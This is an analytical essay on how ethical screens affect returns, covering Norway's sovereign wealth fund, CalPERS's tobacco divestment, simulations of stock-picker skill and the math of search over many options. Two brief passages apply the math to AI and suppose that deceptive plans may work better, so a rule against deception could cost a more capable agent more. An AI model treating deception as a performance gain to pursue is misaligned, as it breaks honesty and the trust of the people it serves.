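An alpha of 5 percent is hard to reconcile with a loss of 0.03 points a year. If the excluded companies made up 2 percent of the unrestricted index and beat the rest by 5 points a year, excluding them would lower the return by 0.10 points. A loss of 0.03 points would require a share of about 0.6 percent, which seems low for a list that has included Wal-Mart and the big tobacco companies. The adjustment for risk may explain part of the gap. Tobacco stocks, for example, tend to move less than the market, so they can have a high alpha in a rising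 market without a much higher return. The two calculations also cover different periods, and the study's list of exclusions stops in 2021.

Berle and colleagues suggest reading the 5 percent as an upper bound on the return difference linked to ethical exclusions, because the fund picks out the worst offenders. Earlier studies of exclusions by the Norwegian fund and Sweden's public pension funds found no significant difference from the funds' benchmarks, but they covered a shorter period.

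The study also tested whether the fund itself causes the excluded companies' high returns by pushing down their prices. The fund owns on average 1.5 percent of each company it invests in, and an early version of the rules gave it two months to sell before an exclusion was announced. Prices dipped only temporarily around the sales and announcements. A boycott can raise later returns only by lowering the price first, so this is evidence that even the world's largest sovereign wealth fund does not create a sin premium on its own. A broader boycott by many institutions might, and the study treats the Norwegian list as a guide to which companies those institutions avoid.

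Companies that the fund readmitted had an alpha of 5.6 percent a year while excluded and no statistically significant alpha afterwards. The boycott theory predicts such a fall. However, few companies have been readmitted, and they had usually closed or sold the business that led to their exclusion, which may itself explain the change in returns. Rio Tinto, for instance, was readmitted in 2019 after selling its interest in the Grasberg mine in Indonesia.

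If the premium is real, excluded companies have a strong reason to reform, because raising money from shareholders would become much cheaper. Yet only 14 percent had changed enough to return, which Berle and colleagues call a puzzle. The offending business may earn more than the company would save by giving it up, or managers may not believe that exclusion raises their costs by anything close to 5 percent.

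### Why Norway suspended its exclusions

In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company servicing warplanes that Israel used in Gaza. On August 25 the fund announced that it had pulled out of five Israeli companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had been used to demolish homes in Gaza, and the American government objected strongly (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026).

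Norwegian politicians then began to worry about which companies might be next. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, warned that the Council might recommend that the fund sell its shares in some of the largest companies in the world. Parliament had Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in mind, because they provide services to the Israeli government. According to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, the fund had $103 billion of its $1.9 trillion invested in these three companies in June 2025.

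That is 5.4 percent of the fund, or nearly 8 percent of its shares. If the three companies beat the rest of the index by 5 points a year, excluding them would cost the equity benchmark about 0.4 points a year, more than ten times the average cost of all the exclusions since 2006. The benchmark would gain as much if they lagged by 5 points. Nobody could know in advance which would happen, but excluding them would be a far larger bet than any the fund's ethical rules had yet required.

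On November 4, 2025, parliament voted to suspend the Council's recommendations on exclusion and asked for a review of the rules. It also told the government to keep the fund broadly diversified and seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, as IPE reported. Three days later the government appointed a committee, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision* (2025). Under the temporary rules, the central bank may readmit companies but not exclude new ones. The bank had announced ten exclusions earlier in the year and was still carrying out five more when the rules changed.

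The low cost the fund reported therefore depends partly on how far the exclusions went. Wal-Mart was the largest company it had ever excluded. When the same principles might have required it to exclude several of the biggest companies in the index, Norway suspended the principles before the fund incurred any cost from doing so. The record shows the cost of excluding a moderate number of mostly smaller companies, but provides little evidence about the cost of applying the rules regardless of size.

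The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on October 15, 2026. It proposed that the Council continue to assess companies but stop recommending what to do about them. The central bank would decide that, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would also let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones.

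The committee would keep the ban on nuclear weapons makers but exempt companies based in the United States, Britain and France, the recognized nuclear powers allied with Norway. This could readmit Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, which is selling Norway frigates. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its pension fund cannot invest in the companies that make it credible. Raymond Johansen, head of Norwegian People's Aid, replied that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity has not understood the danger they pose.

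Readmitting the excluded companies would not recover the gains the fund has already missed. European defence shares rose by 250 percent between early 2022 and the spring of 2026, according to IPE, so the fund would be buying at prices that already reflect the expected rearmament. Its future returns would move closer to those of the unrestricted index, but they could be higher or lower than if it had kept the exclusions.

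Tollersrud quotes the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, who said Norway's reputation would suffer if the country, which has never been richer, could no longer afford ethical investing. The fund's past exclusions cost it 0.03 points a year, which Norway can easily afford, and the argument for changing the rules rests on exclusions that the fund never made.

### CalPERS and tobacco

The CalPERS board voted in 2000 to sell the fund's tobacco shares. Supporters gave financial as well as ethical reasons. Smokers and American states had been suing the industry, and it seemed that damages might ruin some of the companies. That did not happen, and over the following decade tobacco shares did far better than the market.

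Wilshire Associates, a consultant to CalPERS, later estimated that the fund had missed about $3 billion in gains by the end of 2014. The fund's staff recommended lifting the ban, but in December 2016 the board kept it and extended it to money that outside managers run for CalPERS.

The $3 billion loss was about 1 percent of CalPERS's assets, which were close to $300 billion at the end of 2014. Over 14 years, that is roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. CalPERS had a little over half its money in shares, so the loss on the shares alone was about 0.13 points a year, compared with 0.03 for Norway's fund. The comparison is rough because money flowed in and out of CalPERS throughout the period and Wilshire's method differs from the Norwegian one.

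Simple arithmetic explains why excluding one industry cost more than excluding nearly 200 companies for a dozen different reasons. To a close approximation, the yearly cost to an index investor is the excluded companies' share of the index multiplied by the amount by which they beat the rest. Excluding an industry that makes up 1.3 percent of the index and beats it by 10 points a year costs 0.13 points. Excluding sixty coal companies that each make up 0.01 percent of the index and lag it by 3 points gains less than 0.02 points, so adding them makes the exclusion list much longer but reduces its total cost only slightly.

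A varied exclusion list also includes companies whose returns differ, so gains from excluding some can offset losses from excluding others. Norway's fund gained enough from excluding companies for their conduct to make up for nearly a third of what it lost by excluding others for their products. CalPERS's policy excluded only tobacco companies, which sell similar products under similar laws, so when the industry did well, no other exclusions under that policy offset the loss. If the lawsuits against the industry had succeeded, the same concentration would have made the ban look like a good decision.

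CalPERS also sold at a bad time. Fear of the lawsuits had made tobacco shares cheap, and much of their later return came as that fear faded and prices recovered. Norway did not exclude tobacco until 2010, so it still owned the companies for much of the recovery.

### How the dates change the answer

The result for each fund depends heavily on the period measured. Tobacco shares fell for several years from mid-2017 while the market rose, so measuring the CalPERS ban over only those years would show a gain, even though the rule and the excluded companies had barely changed.

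A single year can also change a long average noticeably. Suppose the excluded companies make up 1 percent of an index and beat the rest by 40 points in one year, as weapons makers can when a war begins. The screened index then falls 0.4 points behind that year, which adds 0.02 points to the annual cost when averaged over 20 years. That is two thirds of the total annual cost Norway reports for the period since 2006. If Norway's calculation had ended just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its weapons exclusions would have appeared to cost considerably less.

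The same thing happens with decisions made for financial reasons. The Norwegian managers sold a steel producer in 2018 because of its poor safety record and environmental liabilities. The shares matched the market for the first few years and then slightly beat it, so the sale looked pointless or mildly costly. Later the shares fell behind, and by 2025 the sale had earned the fund 115 million kroner. In 2025, however, the managers' sales of this kind together cost the fund 0.04 points, four times their average yearly gain.

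Norway's total of 2.42 points would change even if excluded and permitted companies earned identical returns from now on. If the market doubled, the total would double to 4.84 points, because the missing money would have grown with the market. If that took ten years, the annual cost would fall from 0.03 points to 0.02, because the same proportional loss would be spread over more years. Critics and defenders of the exclusions could then each cite an accurate figure that supports their view.

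## Skilled fund and stock pickers: why the cost rises with skill

Norway's oil fund lost little by excluding companies, partly because it owns a small piece of almost everything. A stock picker can lose more. A good picker would have bought the best of the forbidden companies, so excluding them costs more than it would for a poor picker, who would have chosen among them more or less at random. Two studies estimate this effect, one by varying how much skill investors believe fund managers have, and the other by varying how much skill a simulated manager really has.

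### Investors who believe in skilled managers

Geczy and colleagues found that screening cost index investors only a few basis points a month, and they also calculated the cost for investors who trust the skill of fund managers. They studied 894 American stock funds that charged no sales fee and had at least three years of returns under their current manager. Only 34 applied an ethical screen, and some of those avoided little besides tobacco. The data ran from July 1963 to December 2001, though most funds had much shorter histories.

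For each type of investor, the study compared the best portfolio drawn from all 894 funds with the best one drawn from the 34, using the risk-adjusted score described in the first section. Economists call the difference in scores a certainty-equivalent loss, because a portfolio's score equals the guaranteed return above the risk-free rate that the investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

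The result depends on what the investor believes about managers' skill before looking at any fund's record. Skill here means the return, before expenses, that a manager earns beyond that of passive portfolios with the same exposures. An investor who rules out skill expects every fund to lag those portfolios by its expenses and trading costs, whatever its record. Others think skill is possible and revise their opinion of each fund based on its record. At the extreme, an investor has no prior opinion and takes the record at face value.

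The table shows the loss in basis points a month for investors who fully trust one of three models of stock returns.

| Belief about fund managers | Market exposure explains returns | Market, size and value | Market, size, value and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has skill | 7 | 31 | 37 |
| 1 in 40 adds more than 2% a year | 7 | 38 | 46 |
| 1 in 40 adds more than 6% a year | 99 | 150 | 149 |
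| A fund's record reveals its skill | 1,431 | 1,542 | 1,580 |

These figures come from the 2005 working paper. Geczy and colleagues published it in a journal in 2021 with a new preface and only the references updated, so the figures still stand. (One passage of the working paper gives some of the last row as percentages, but its tables show that they are basis points.)

A little faith in managers' skill changes the cost only slightly, because the investor still attributes most of a good record to luck. An investor with more faith moves from index funds to funds that have done well recently, and most of the best performers are outside the group of 34. In the last row, an investor who trusts the market model and can choose any fund puts 93 percent of the money into the Schroder Ultra Fund. The screened investor puts 96 percent into a Bridgeway fund that had beaten comparable passive portfolios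 by 187 basis points a month, an extraordinary record, though Schroder's looked even better.

### Why the largest figures are not real losses

The figure of 1,431 basis points a month, or more than 14 percent, is what an investor would expect to lose by choosing screened funds if the best past performers could be relied on to repeat their success. Geczy and colleagues call it a perceived cost, and no investor lost that much. By the formula in the first section, a loss that large requires an unrestricted portfolio with an annual Sharpe ratio of at least 3, compared with 0.40 for the example portfolio there.

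Luck alone can make a screen look costly. Suppose no manager has any skill and each fund's record is an independent draw from the same bell curve. On average, the best of 894 records will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 34 about 2.1. An investor who mistakes these records for skill will conclude that the screen costs 1.1 standard deviations of performance, even though it costs nothing.

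The limiting case also depends heavily on a few funds. When Geczy and colleagues kept only funds open to ordinary savers with a minimum investment of $2,500 or less, the loss under the market model fell from 1,431 to 360 basis points a month. The screened investor still chose the same Bridgeway fund, so most of the original loss came from star funds that small savers could not buy.

The method may overstate the skill of the best-performing funds because it evaluates each fund separately. Christopher Jones and Jay Shanken proposed evaluating each manager partly by how all the others have done, which moves estimates of skill for managers with exceptional records closer to the average. An investor using this approach would expect to lose less from screening.

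Track records may still have some predictive value. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors pour money into successful funds until the funds are too big to repeat their success. If so, past alpha would not predict future alpha. But the 2021 preface cites a study by Busse and Irvine, who found that estimates made with the same statistical approach did predict later performance. Part of the 99 basis points in the table could therefore be real. The study behind the table cannot show how much, because it does not follow the chosen portfolios after 2001.

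Its screen also excludes far more than a list of forbidden stocks would. An investor who can choose only from the 34 funds gives up 96 percent of the managers, while a talented manager who merely had to avoid tobacco could still use most of that talent. The average screened fund had slightly higher estimated skill than the average unscreened one, by about 13 basis points a month. That higher average does little for an investor who wants only the very best funds, because a group of 860 has more exceptional records than a group of 34.

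Geczy and colleagues then narrowed the 34 funds to the 18 that avoided alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Under the market model, this left the index investor's loss at 7 basis points a month but raised the loss from 99 to 113 basis points a month for an investor who thought 1 manager in 40 adds more than 6 percent a year.

### A simulation in which the skill is known

In their 2008 paper, *The Cost of Socially Responsible Investing*, Timothy Adler and Mark Kritzman simulated stock returns instead of using historical ones. They decided in advance how skilled their investors would be, so they didn't have to tell skill from luck. Adam Jared Apt, a financial adviser, described the method in Advisor Perspectives, an online publication for advisers, after hearing Kritzman speak.

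Adler and Kritzman simulated returns for a large number of stocks by drawing them from a normal distribution, with the spread between stocks taken from a real index such as the S&P 500. A simulated manager picked a portfolio, with a slightly better than even chance of being right about each stock. Adler and Kritzman then removed 10, 20 or 30 percent of the stocks at random, and the manager picked from the rest. They ran each simulation 10,000 times, covering periods of 5, 10 and 20 years.

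The average cost rose with the share of stocks excluded, the manager's skill, and the spread between the best and worst stocks. The table gives the average loss for a fund that starts with $1 billion, holds 100 stocks and ranks 52 percent of them correctly, when 20 percent of stocks are excluded and the market returns 8 percent a year. The last column converts the five-year loss into percentage points of annual return.

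| Index | Loss after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Return lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | $11.6 million | $34.0 million | $145.4 million | 0.17 |
| MSCI EAFE (developed markets outside North America) | $12.2 million | $35.7 million | $152.9 million | 0.18 |
| MSCI World (developed markets) | $14.4 million | $42.2 million | $180.6 million | 0.21 |
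| MSCI ACWI (developed and emerging markets) | $20.7 million | $60.5 million | $257.5 million | 0.30 |

At 8 percent a year, a $1 billion fund would grow to $1,469 million in five years. Ending up $11.6 million short is a loss of 0.8 percent over the whole period, or about 0.17 percentage points of return a year. The same calculation for the widest index gives 0.30 percentage points a year. This agrees with Goodridge and Jantz (2013), of the ethical investment firm NorthStar, who report that Kritzman confirmed a cost of 0.3 percent a year in conversation.

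Kritzman usually presented the cost in dollars. In the abstract of a 2013 talk to Boston QWAFAFEW, a group for quantitative investment analysts, he said that a $1 billion fund would sacrifice about $270 million over 20 years, enough for more than 5,000 years of college at $50,000 a year. But he compared a shortfall at the end of the 20 years with tuition at the time of the talk. Discounted at the fund's assumed 8 percent return, $270 million is worth about $58 million at the start, enough for fewer than 1,200 years of college.

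Even so, 0.30 points a year is ten times the loss that Norway's fund reports on its shares. That fund excluded far less than 20 percent of the market.

### Why a better picker loses more

A simplified version of the simulation shows where the cost comes from. Suppose the yearly returns of 500 stocks have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points around their average, and a manager buys the 100 with the highest forecasts. If the manager is right 52 percent of the time about whether a stock will beat the average, and forecasts and returns follow a bell curve, then the correlation between them, which the first section defined as skill, is about 0.06.

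The manager's expected advantage over the market is skill × 25 points × selectivity. Selectivity is how many standard deviations the average chosen stock's forecast is above the mean forecast. Choosing the top 100 of 500 stocks gives a selectivity of 1.40. If a random exclusion leaves 400 stocks, the manager has to go further down the list to find 100, and selectivity falls to 1.27.

| Forecasts that are right | Skill | Yearly advantage, all 500 stocks | Yearly advantage, 400 stocks | Cost of the exclusion |
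|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 0.06 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 55% | 0.16 | 5.5 points | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10.8 points | 9.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 100% | 1 | 35.0 points | 31.8 points | 3.2 points |

The exclusion takes about 9 percent of a manager's advantage at every level of skill, so the cost rises from zero for a manager who guesses to more than 3 points a year for one with perfect foresight. At 52 percent skill, the cost is close to the 0.17 points that Adler and Kritzman found for the S&P 500 with a more elaborate method.

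Here the manager always holds 100 stocks in equal amounts, so the cost is proportional to skill. If the manager made bigger bets as the forecasts improved, the certainty-equivalent cost would grow roughly with the square of skill, just as the cost of excluding one sector grew with the square of its alpha.

The cost also depends on whether the manager has skill in picking among the excluded companies. Some of Kritzman's critics pointed out that managers restrict themselves all the time, for instance by ignoring Nigerian stocks. Kritzman replied that a manager with no skill in Nigerian stocks loses nothing by avoiding them, and that the cost comes from restricting the stocks in which the manager does have skill. By that reasoning, a ban on oil companies would hurt an energy specialist much more than a manager who knows only software.

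### The dispute over the simulation

The paper attracted little notice until about 2013, when students were pressing universities to sell their fossil fuel shares and Kritzman cited it as evidence of what that would cost. Adam Kanzer, of the ethical fund company Domini, objected in Advisor Perspectives that nobody excludes companies at random. An investor who sells all oil stocks removes a group that rises and falls together, which changes the portfolio's risks as well as its size. Kanzer (2013), in *Letter to the Editor*, added that applying the model to real screens would mean replacing the random deletions with actual ones.

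Random deletion isolates the cost of having fewer choices. It removes good and bad investments in equal proportion, so the result does not depend on whether oil or tobacco did well. But it cannot measure the cost of a particular screen. A skilled manager loses less than in the simulation if the excluded companies have poor prospects, since the manager would have bought few of them anyway, and more if they include many of the manager's best ideas.

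Goodridge and Jantz objected that the $270 million figure assumed the removal of too many stocks, 20 percent of those available. They wrote that the entire energy sector was about half that share, and that the 200 largest fossil fuel companies made up less than 5 percent of the available stocks. They concluded that the cost should be half as large for the sector and a quarter as large for the 200 companies. The simplified calculation above gives almost the same reductions. On a world index, dropping the 200 companies would then cost about 0.07 or 0.08 points a year.

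They also dismissed 0.3 percent a year as statistically undetectable. It would be very hard to detect in a real fund's returns, but on $1 billion it amounts to $3 million in the first year.

Paul Ruud, an economist at Vassar College, wrote *Revisiting “The Cost of Socially Responsible Investing”* in Advisor Perspectives after Swarthmore College cited the paper to support its estimate that divestment would cost it more than $15 million over ten years. Ruud accepts that the best restricted portfolio cannot be better in expectation than the best unrestricted one, and predicts that ethical investing has a small cost. He objects that the model is very sensitive to its assumptions, and that reasonable changes to them make the cost trivial.

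In a longer critique, which the campaign group Fossil Free summarized, Ruud argues that the simulated manager is unlike most active managers because it holds 250 stocks out of only 500. This inflates the cost. In the simplified calculation, a manager who is right 52 percent of the time and holds 250 stocks loses 0.3 points a year to the exclusion instead of 0.2, because 250 is well over half of the 400 that remain. Ruud also faults the model for ignoring how stocks move together, which real managers use to control risk and find replacements.

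According to the same summary, Ruud found that the model gives only about even odds that an ethical investor ends up worse off. The expected cost can still be real. A bet on red at a European roulette table loses just over 51 percent of the time, and that is enough for casinos to profit. Apt's answer to this kind of argument was that averages are most useful when someone can repeat the bet many times, whereas an endowment has only one history. The expected cost is still the right number for comparing policies in advance, but a university that divests may well come out ahead.

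In *Letters to the Editor*, Kritzman (2013) replied to Kanzer that the result follows from logic and concerns investors with real skill. He imagined an investor who can almost always identify the best of 1,000 companies. If she may choose from only two of them, the best company is almost certainly not available to her. "Constraints are costly, which is not to say they are bad," he wrote. He had already said that the argument does not apply to index funds. Kanzer's main evidence was an index of 400 screened companies that had kept up with the market for 18 years. It does not count against the argument, because nobody had picked the index's stocks for their expected returns.

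The reply makes the argument sounder but less important in practice. Kritzman believes markets price individual stocks efficiently and that trying to pick winners is generally a waste of effort. When a listener at his talk raised this, he conceded that the restriction would have no cost without superior returns from stock picking. The $270 million is therefore an estimate for a kind of manager he thinks is very rare.

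### Real skill and imagined skill

Apt restated the result in Advisor Perspectives' *Letters to the Editor* (2013): "No excess return from stock picking, no cost. Small excess return, small cost". An experiment by Humphrey and Tan supports the first half. They simulated portfolios like those of typical stock funds, removed differences in managers' skill, fees and trading costs, and found that screening did not affect return or risk.

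One test of a stock-picking method seems to contradict the second half, but a cost of the size Adler and Kritzman found would not show up in its figures. TIAS's *Further evidence no significant performance cost to social screening* describes portfolios built from the top quarter of companies ranked by a quantitative model. The unscreened portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.28, and so did portfolios screened for defence, nuclear power, the environment or all the study's criteria together. If a portfolio's volatility is 4.5 percent a month, losing 0.2 percentage points of return a year lowers its monthly Sharpe ratio by less than 0.004, a difference that rounding to two decimal places can hide.

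The cost of an exclusion depends on how skilled investors actually are, so those who overestimate their skill also overestimate the cost. Apt thinks that stock-picking skill exists but is extremely rare, and that most managers who claim it are mistaken. An overconfident manager may therefore object strongly to a screen that costs clients nothing.

Someone could make the opposite error by testing a prohibition on a weak optimizer, finding that it doesn't reduce performance, and assuming the same will be true of a strong one. In the simplified calculation, the same exclusion costs nothing at 50 percent accuracy but one percentage point of return a year at 60 percent. If AI systems behave the same way, which the investing evidence cannot establish, measurements on today's models could understate how much the same rules will reduce the performance of more capable ones.

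## Whether the cost shrinks or grows as the number of options grows

A more capable optimizer often has more options as well as better forecasts. Whether the extra options reduce the loss from an exclusion depends on how the optimizer uses them. An investor who only wants to spread risk loses almost nothing by excluding a tenth of a large market. A skilled investor who bets on every stock loses about the same share of their advantage in a large market as in a small one, so the loss grows with the advantage. An optimizer looking for the single best option usually loses less as the number of options grows, but it can lose more if the forbidden options are among the best.

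The calculations in the next three subsections use assumed inputs for illustration. Each excludes 10 percent of the options unless stated otherwise.

### Spreading risk

Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into N companies. Each company's return is the market's return plus its own fluctuation, which has volatility s and is unrelated to the other companies' fluctuations. The portfolio's company-specific variance is then s² ÷ N. If the investor excludes a fraction f of the companies, this variance rises to s² ÷ ((1 − f)N).

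With s at 30 percent and 500 companies, excluding 10 percent of them raises the company-specific variance from 0.00018 to 0.00020. A market with 15 percent volatility has a variance of 0.0225, so total variance rises by less than 0.1 percent. For an investor with the risk penalty that Geczy and colleagues used, this is equivalent to losing 0.003 percent a year. The increase is inversely proportional to N, so total variance would rise by about 0.8 percent in a market of 50 companies and by less than 0.01 percent in a market of 5,000.

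Excluding a whole industry has a different effect, because companies in the same industry rise and fall together. Suppose the market has ten industries of equal size, and the companies in each share fluctuations that are independent of other industries and have 10 percent volatility. Excluding one industry raises the variance from these fluctuations from 0.01 ÷ 10 to 0.01 ÷ 9, which adds about half a percent to total variance. This increase is small, but it stays the same however many companies each industry contains.

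Humphrey and Tan (2013), in *Does it Really Hurt to be Responsible?*, tested the effect of real screens on risk. They drew 10,000 random portfolios of 100 companies from the S&P 500, then another 10,000 after removing companies involved in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons, the military or nuclear power. The screen removed an average of 73 companies a year but made no significant difference to return or risk. When they repeated the test with larger portfolios, the screen significantly raised company-specific risk only once the portfolios reached 400 companies.

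This result need not contradict the formula, because a statistically significant difference can be very small. Any two selections of 400 companies from the same 500 overlap so much that they differ little by chance, which makes a small effect of the screen easier to detect. The test also measured risk relative to the S&P 500, which a portfolio of 400 permitted companies cannot follow exactly because the screen excludes 73 of the companies in the index.

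### Betting on every stock

A skilled investor wants more than low risk. The usual measure of success is the information ratio, which is the average return above the benchmark divided by the tracking error. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed a formula for it that finance researchers call the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = skill × √breadth

The ratio of expected gain to risk grows with the square root of breadth, the number of independent bets, because the risks of independent bets partly cancel. If each bet carries one unit of risk and has an expected gain of 0.02, then N bets have an expected gain of 0.02 × N but a total risk of only √N, so the ratio is 0.02 × √N.

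Excluding a fraction f of the bets reduces the ratio to skill × √((1 − f)N). The proportional loss is 1 − √(1 − f), which is 5.1 percent when f is 10 percent and 10.6 percent when f is 20 percent. This proportional loss does not depend on N, but the absolute loss grows with √N. The table assumes a skill of 0.02 and a tracking error of 4 percent a year.

| Independent bets | Information ratio, all bets | After excluding 10% | Return lost per year |
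|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.04 points |
| 500 | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.09 points |
| 2,500 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.21 points |
| 10,000 | 2.000 | 1.897 | 0.41 points |

The loss grows even faster for an investor who takes more risk when the opportunities are better. For such an investor, the value of the bets is proportional to the square of the information ratio, which equals skill² × N. Each bet contributes the same amount, so excluding a tenth of them removes a tenth of the value, and the loss grows in proportion to N.

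The CFA Institute teaches analysts a version of the law that adds a term, the transfer coefficient, which is the correlation between the positions a manager holds and those the forecasts imply. A manager who follows the forecasts on the permitted stocks and holds no position in the others has a transfer coefficient of √(1 − f), which gives the same loss.

The law's weak point is breadth, the number of independent bets. Ten stocks that all depend on the oil price are not ten independent bets, and Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, notes that earlier versions of the law gave no way to determine breadth for realistic portfolios. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* instead estimates the information ratio as a manager's average skill divided by the standard deviation of that skill over time. If measured skill varied only through luck, its standard deviation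 over N independent bets would be about 1 ÷ √N, which gives Grinold's formula. But a manager's whole method may work in some years and fail in others, and adding stocks does not average out this variation.

Suppose average skill is 0.02 and it varies by 0.04 from year to year, beyond the variation due to luck. The information ratio can never exceed 0.5, however many stocks the manager follows. Excluding 10 percent of the stocks lowers the ratio by about 3 percent in a market of 500 stocks and by 0.6 percent in a market of 5,000. The constant 5 percent loss therefore applies only in the limiting case where the manager's bets are independent.

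The loss also shrinks as the market grows for a manager who holds a fixed number of stocks. The stock picker in the previous section, who was right 52 percent of the time and always held 100 stocks, lost 0.2 points a year when an exclusion removed a fifth of a 500-stock market. In a market of 5,000, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.13 points, because the manager buys only the top 2 percent of stocks and the next-ranked stocks have forecasts almost as good.

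### Looking for the single best option

Some optimizers, such as a company choosing a factory site, need only one option. If an exclusion removes a tenth of the options at random, the best one is still available nine times out of ten. When the best one is removed, the loss is the gap between it and the best option left.

When payoffs follow a bell curve, the best options' payoffs get closer together as the number of options grows. The table gives payoffs in standard deviations above the average option.

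| Number of options | Expected payoff of the best | Loss if a random tenth is forbidden | Loss if the best tenth is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 (3.5%) | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.04 (1.5%) | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.03 (0.9%) | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.02 (0.4%) | 3.58 |

The loss from a random exclusion shrinks, but slowly. Going from ten options to a million reduces it by only about three fifths.

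The percentage loss from exclusion does not shrink as the number of options grows if payoffs have heavy tails, meaning that a few options pay vastly more than the rest. Suppose the chance that an option pays more than x is 1 ÷ xᵃ. With many options, the expected payoff of the best one is proportional to N^(1/a), where N is the number of options, so excluding a random fraction f of them lowers that payoff by a fraction 1 − (1 − f)^(1/a). If a is 2, excluding 10 percent of the options lowers it by 5.1 percent whether there are a thousand options or a million. The best payoff is about 32 times as large with a million options, so the absolute loss is too.

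The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme from random exclusion, where the forbidden options are the best tenth. The optimizer can then get a payoff of at most about 1.3 standard deviations, however many options there are, so it loses any gain above that level that a larger search would have found.

A much weaker link between being forbidden and having a high payoff has a similar effect if the set is large enough. Suppose forbidden options make up a tenth of the total and their payoffs are one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread. Among 100 options, the best forbidden one is expected to beat the best permitted one by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Among a million, the gap is more than 0.5, because a small difference in averages has a large effect on which options rank at the very top.

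An AI agent choosing one plan from many is more like this kind of searcher than like an index fund. If deceptive plans tend to work somewhat better, the performance an agent loses by following a rule against deception could grow as it becomes able to think of more plans. Researchers would have to measure whether that happens, for instance as language models get larger.

### What funds with more screens have earned

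Economists have compared responsible funds that apply few screens with those that apply many. This is only an indirect test of the formulas, because adding screens raises the share of companies a fund excludes without changing the number of companies in the market.

The best-known comparison, *Beyond Dichotomy* (Barnett and Salomon, 2006), studied 61 American funds from 1972 to 2000. Returns fell as the number of screens rose, then partly recovered among the funds with the most screens. The paper attributed the fall to poorer diversification, and the recovery to strict screening leading funds to better-managed and more stable companies. If so, the results combine the loss from having fewer options with the benefit of better information.

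*The performance of socially responsible funds* (Capelle-Blancard and Monjon, 2011) reprints the estimates. Each fund's risk-adjusted return changes by −0.202 × n + 0.014 × n², where n is the number of screens, so returns are lowest at about seven screens. If these figures are percentage points of monthly return, they imply that a fund with seven screens lagged a fund with one by 0.54 points a month, or more than 6 points a year. In Adler and Kritzman's simulation, excluding a fifth of the market cost a skilled manager at most 0.3 points a year. A gap twenty times as large probably reflects other differences between the funds. Both coefficients have t-statistics of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

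Lee, Humphrey and colleagues (2010), in *Socially responsible investment fund performance*, objected that Barnett and Salomon assumed each fund's market exposure stayed constant for up to 29 years. They studied 61 American stock funds from 1989 to 2006 and re-estimated the exposures every three years. After adjusting for market, size, value and momentum, they found that each additional screen was associated with a fall in alpha of 0.7 percentage points a year. This implies a difference of 7 percentage points a year between funds with one screen and funds with eleven.

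That figure is also hard to believe as a cost of having fewer options. Lee and colleagues found no relation between the number of screens and a fund's raw return, Sharpe ratio, or alpha against the market alone. A loss of 7 points a year would normally show up in raw returns, unless the heavily screened funds' factor exposures happened to make up for it. They also found that company-specific risk did not rise with the number of screens, as the diversification formula would lead one to expect.

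In France, Capelle-Blancard and Monjon found the same fall and recovery among 116 funds between 2004 and 2007, with the low point at five screens. But the recovery depends on only nine funds, the ones with more than five screens. When the regression also included an indicator of whether a fund had any screens, the number of screens no longer mattered.

The French study's comparison of two types of screen is more useful. Screens that exclude whole sectors, such as tobacco or nuclear power, were associated with lower returns, while screens that apply the same standard of conduct to every sector had no significant effect. This fits the calculation in which removing an industry costs more than removing scattered companies, and resembles Norway's experience, where product exclusions lowered returns and conduct exclusions raised them. However, few of the French funds used conduct screens, so the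 estimate for those screens is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the sector screens.

The pattern differs between countries. Pena and Cortez examined 330 American and European funds from 2003 to 2014 in *Social screening and mutual fund performance*. As the number of screens grew, the returns of Scandinavian funds fell and then recovered. The returns of American funds rose and then fell, which contradicts Barnett and Salomon's result for the same country. Returns fell steadily in Britain, and the other countries and the sample as a whole showed no clear relation.

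The number of screens is a poor measure of how much a fund excludes. When Humphrey and Tan used industry codes to identify alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons companies, those four screens together never removed more than ten companies from the S&P 500 at one time. A single screen for labour practices could remove many more. Six of the eight studies that Capelle-Blancard and Monjon reviewed found that more screening lowers performance, as theory predicts. None of them provides a believable estimate of the size of the effect or tests whether it depends on the number of companies available.

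### When a few companies dominate the index

The diversification formula applies to equal holdings, but most index funds hold companies in proportion to their market value. Company-specific variance is then s² × Σw², where w is each company's share of the portfolio and Σ sums over all companies. 1 ÷ Σw² is called the effective number of holdings, because a portfolio of that many equal holdings would have the same company-specific variance.

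The effective number of companies can fall while the actual number rises. An index of 500 equally weighted companies has an effective number of 500. Suppose a second index has 5,000 companies, of which the ten largest make up 2.5 percent each and the others share the remaining 75 percent equally. Its Σw² is 0.00636, so its effective number is only 157. It spreads company-specific risk less than a third as well as the first index, despite having ten times as many companies.

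Excluding one of the ten largest companies from this index raises the effective number to 166, because the remaining money is spread more evenly. In general, excluding a company raises the effective number if its weight is more than about 2 divided by the effective number before the exclusion, or 1.3 percent here. By this measure, a screen that removes a very large company can improve diversification.

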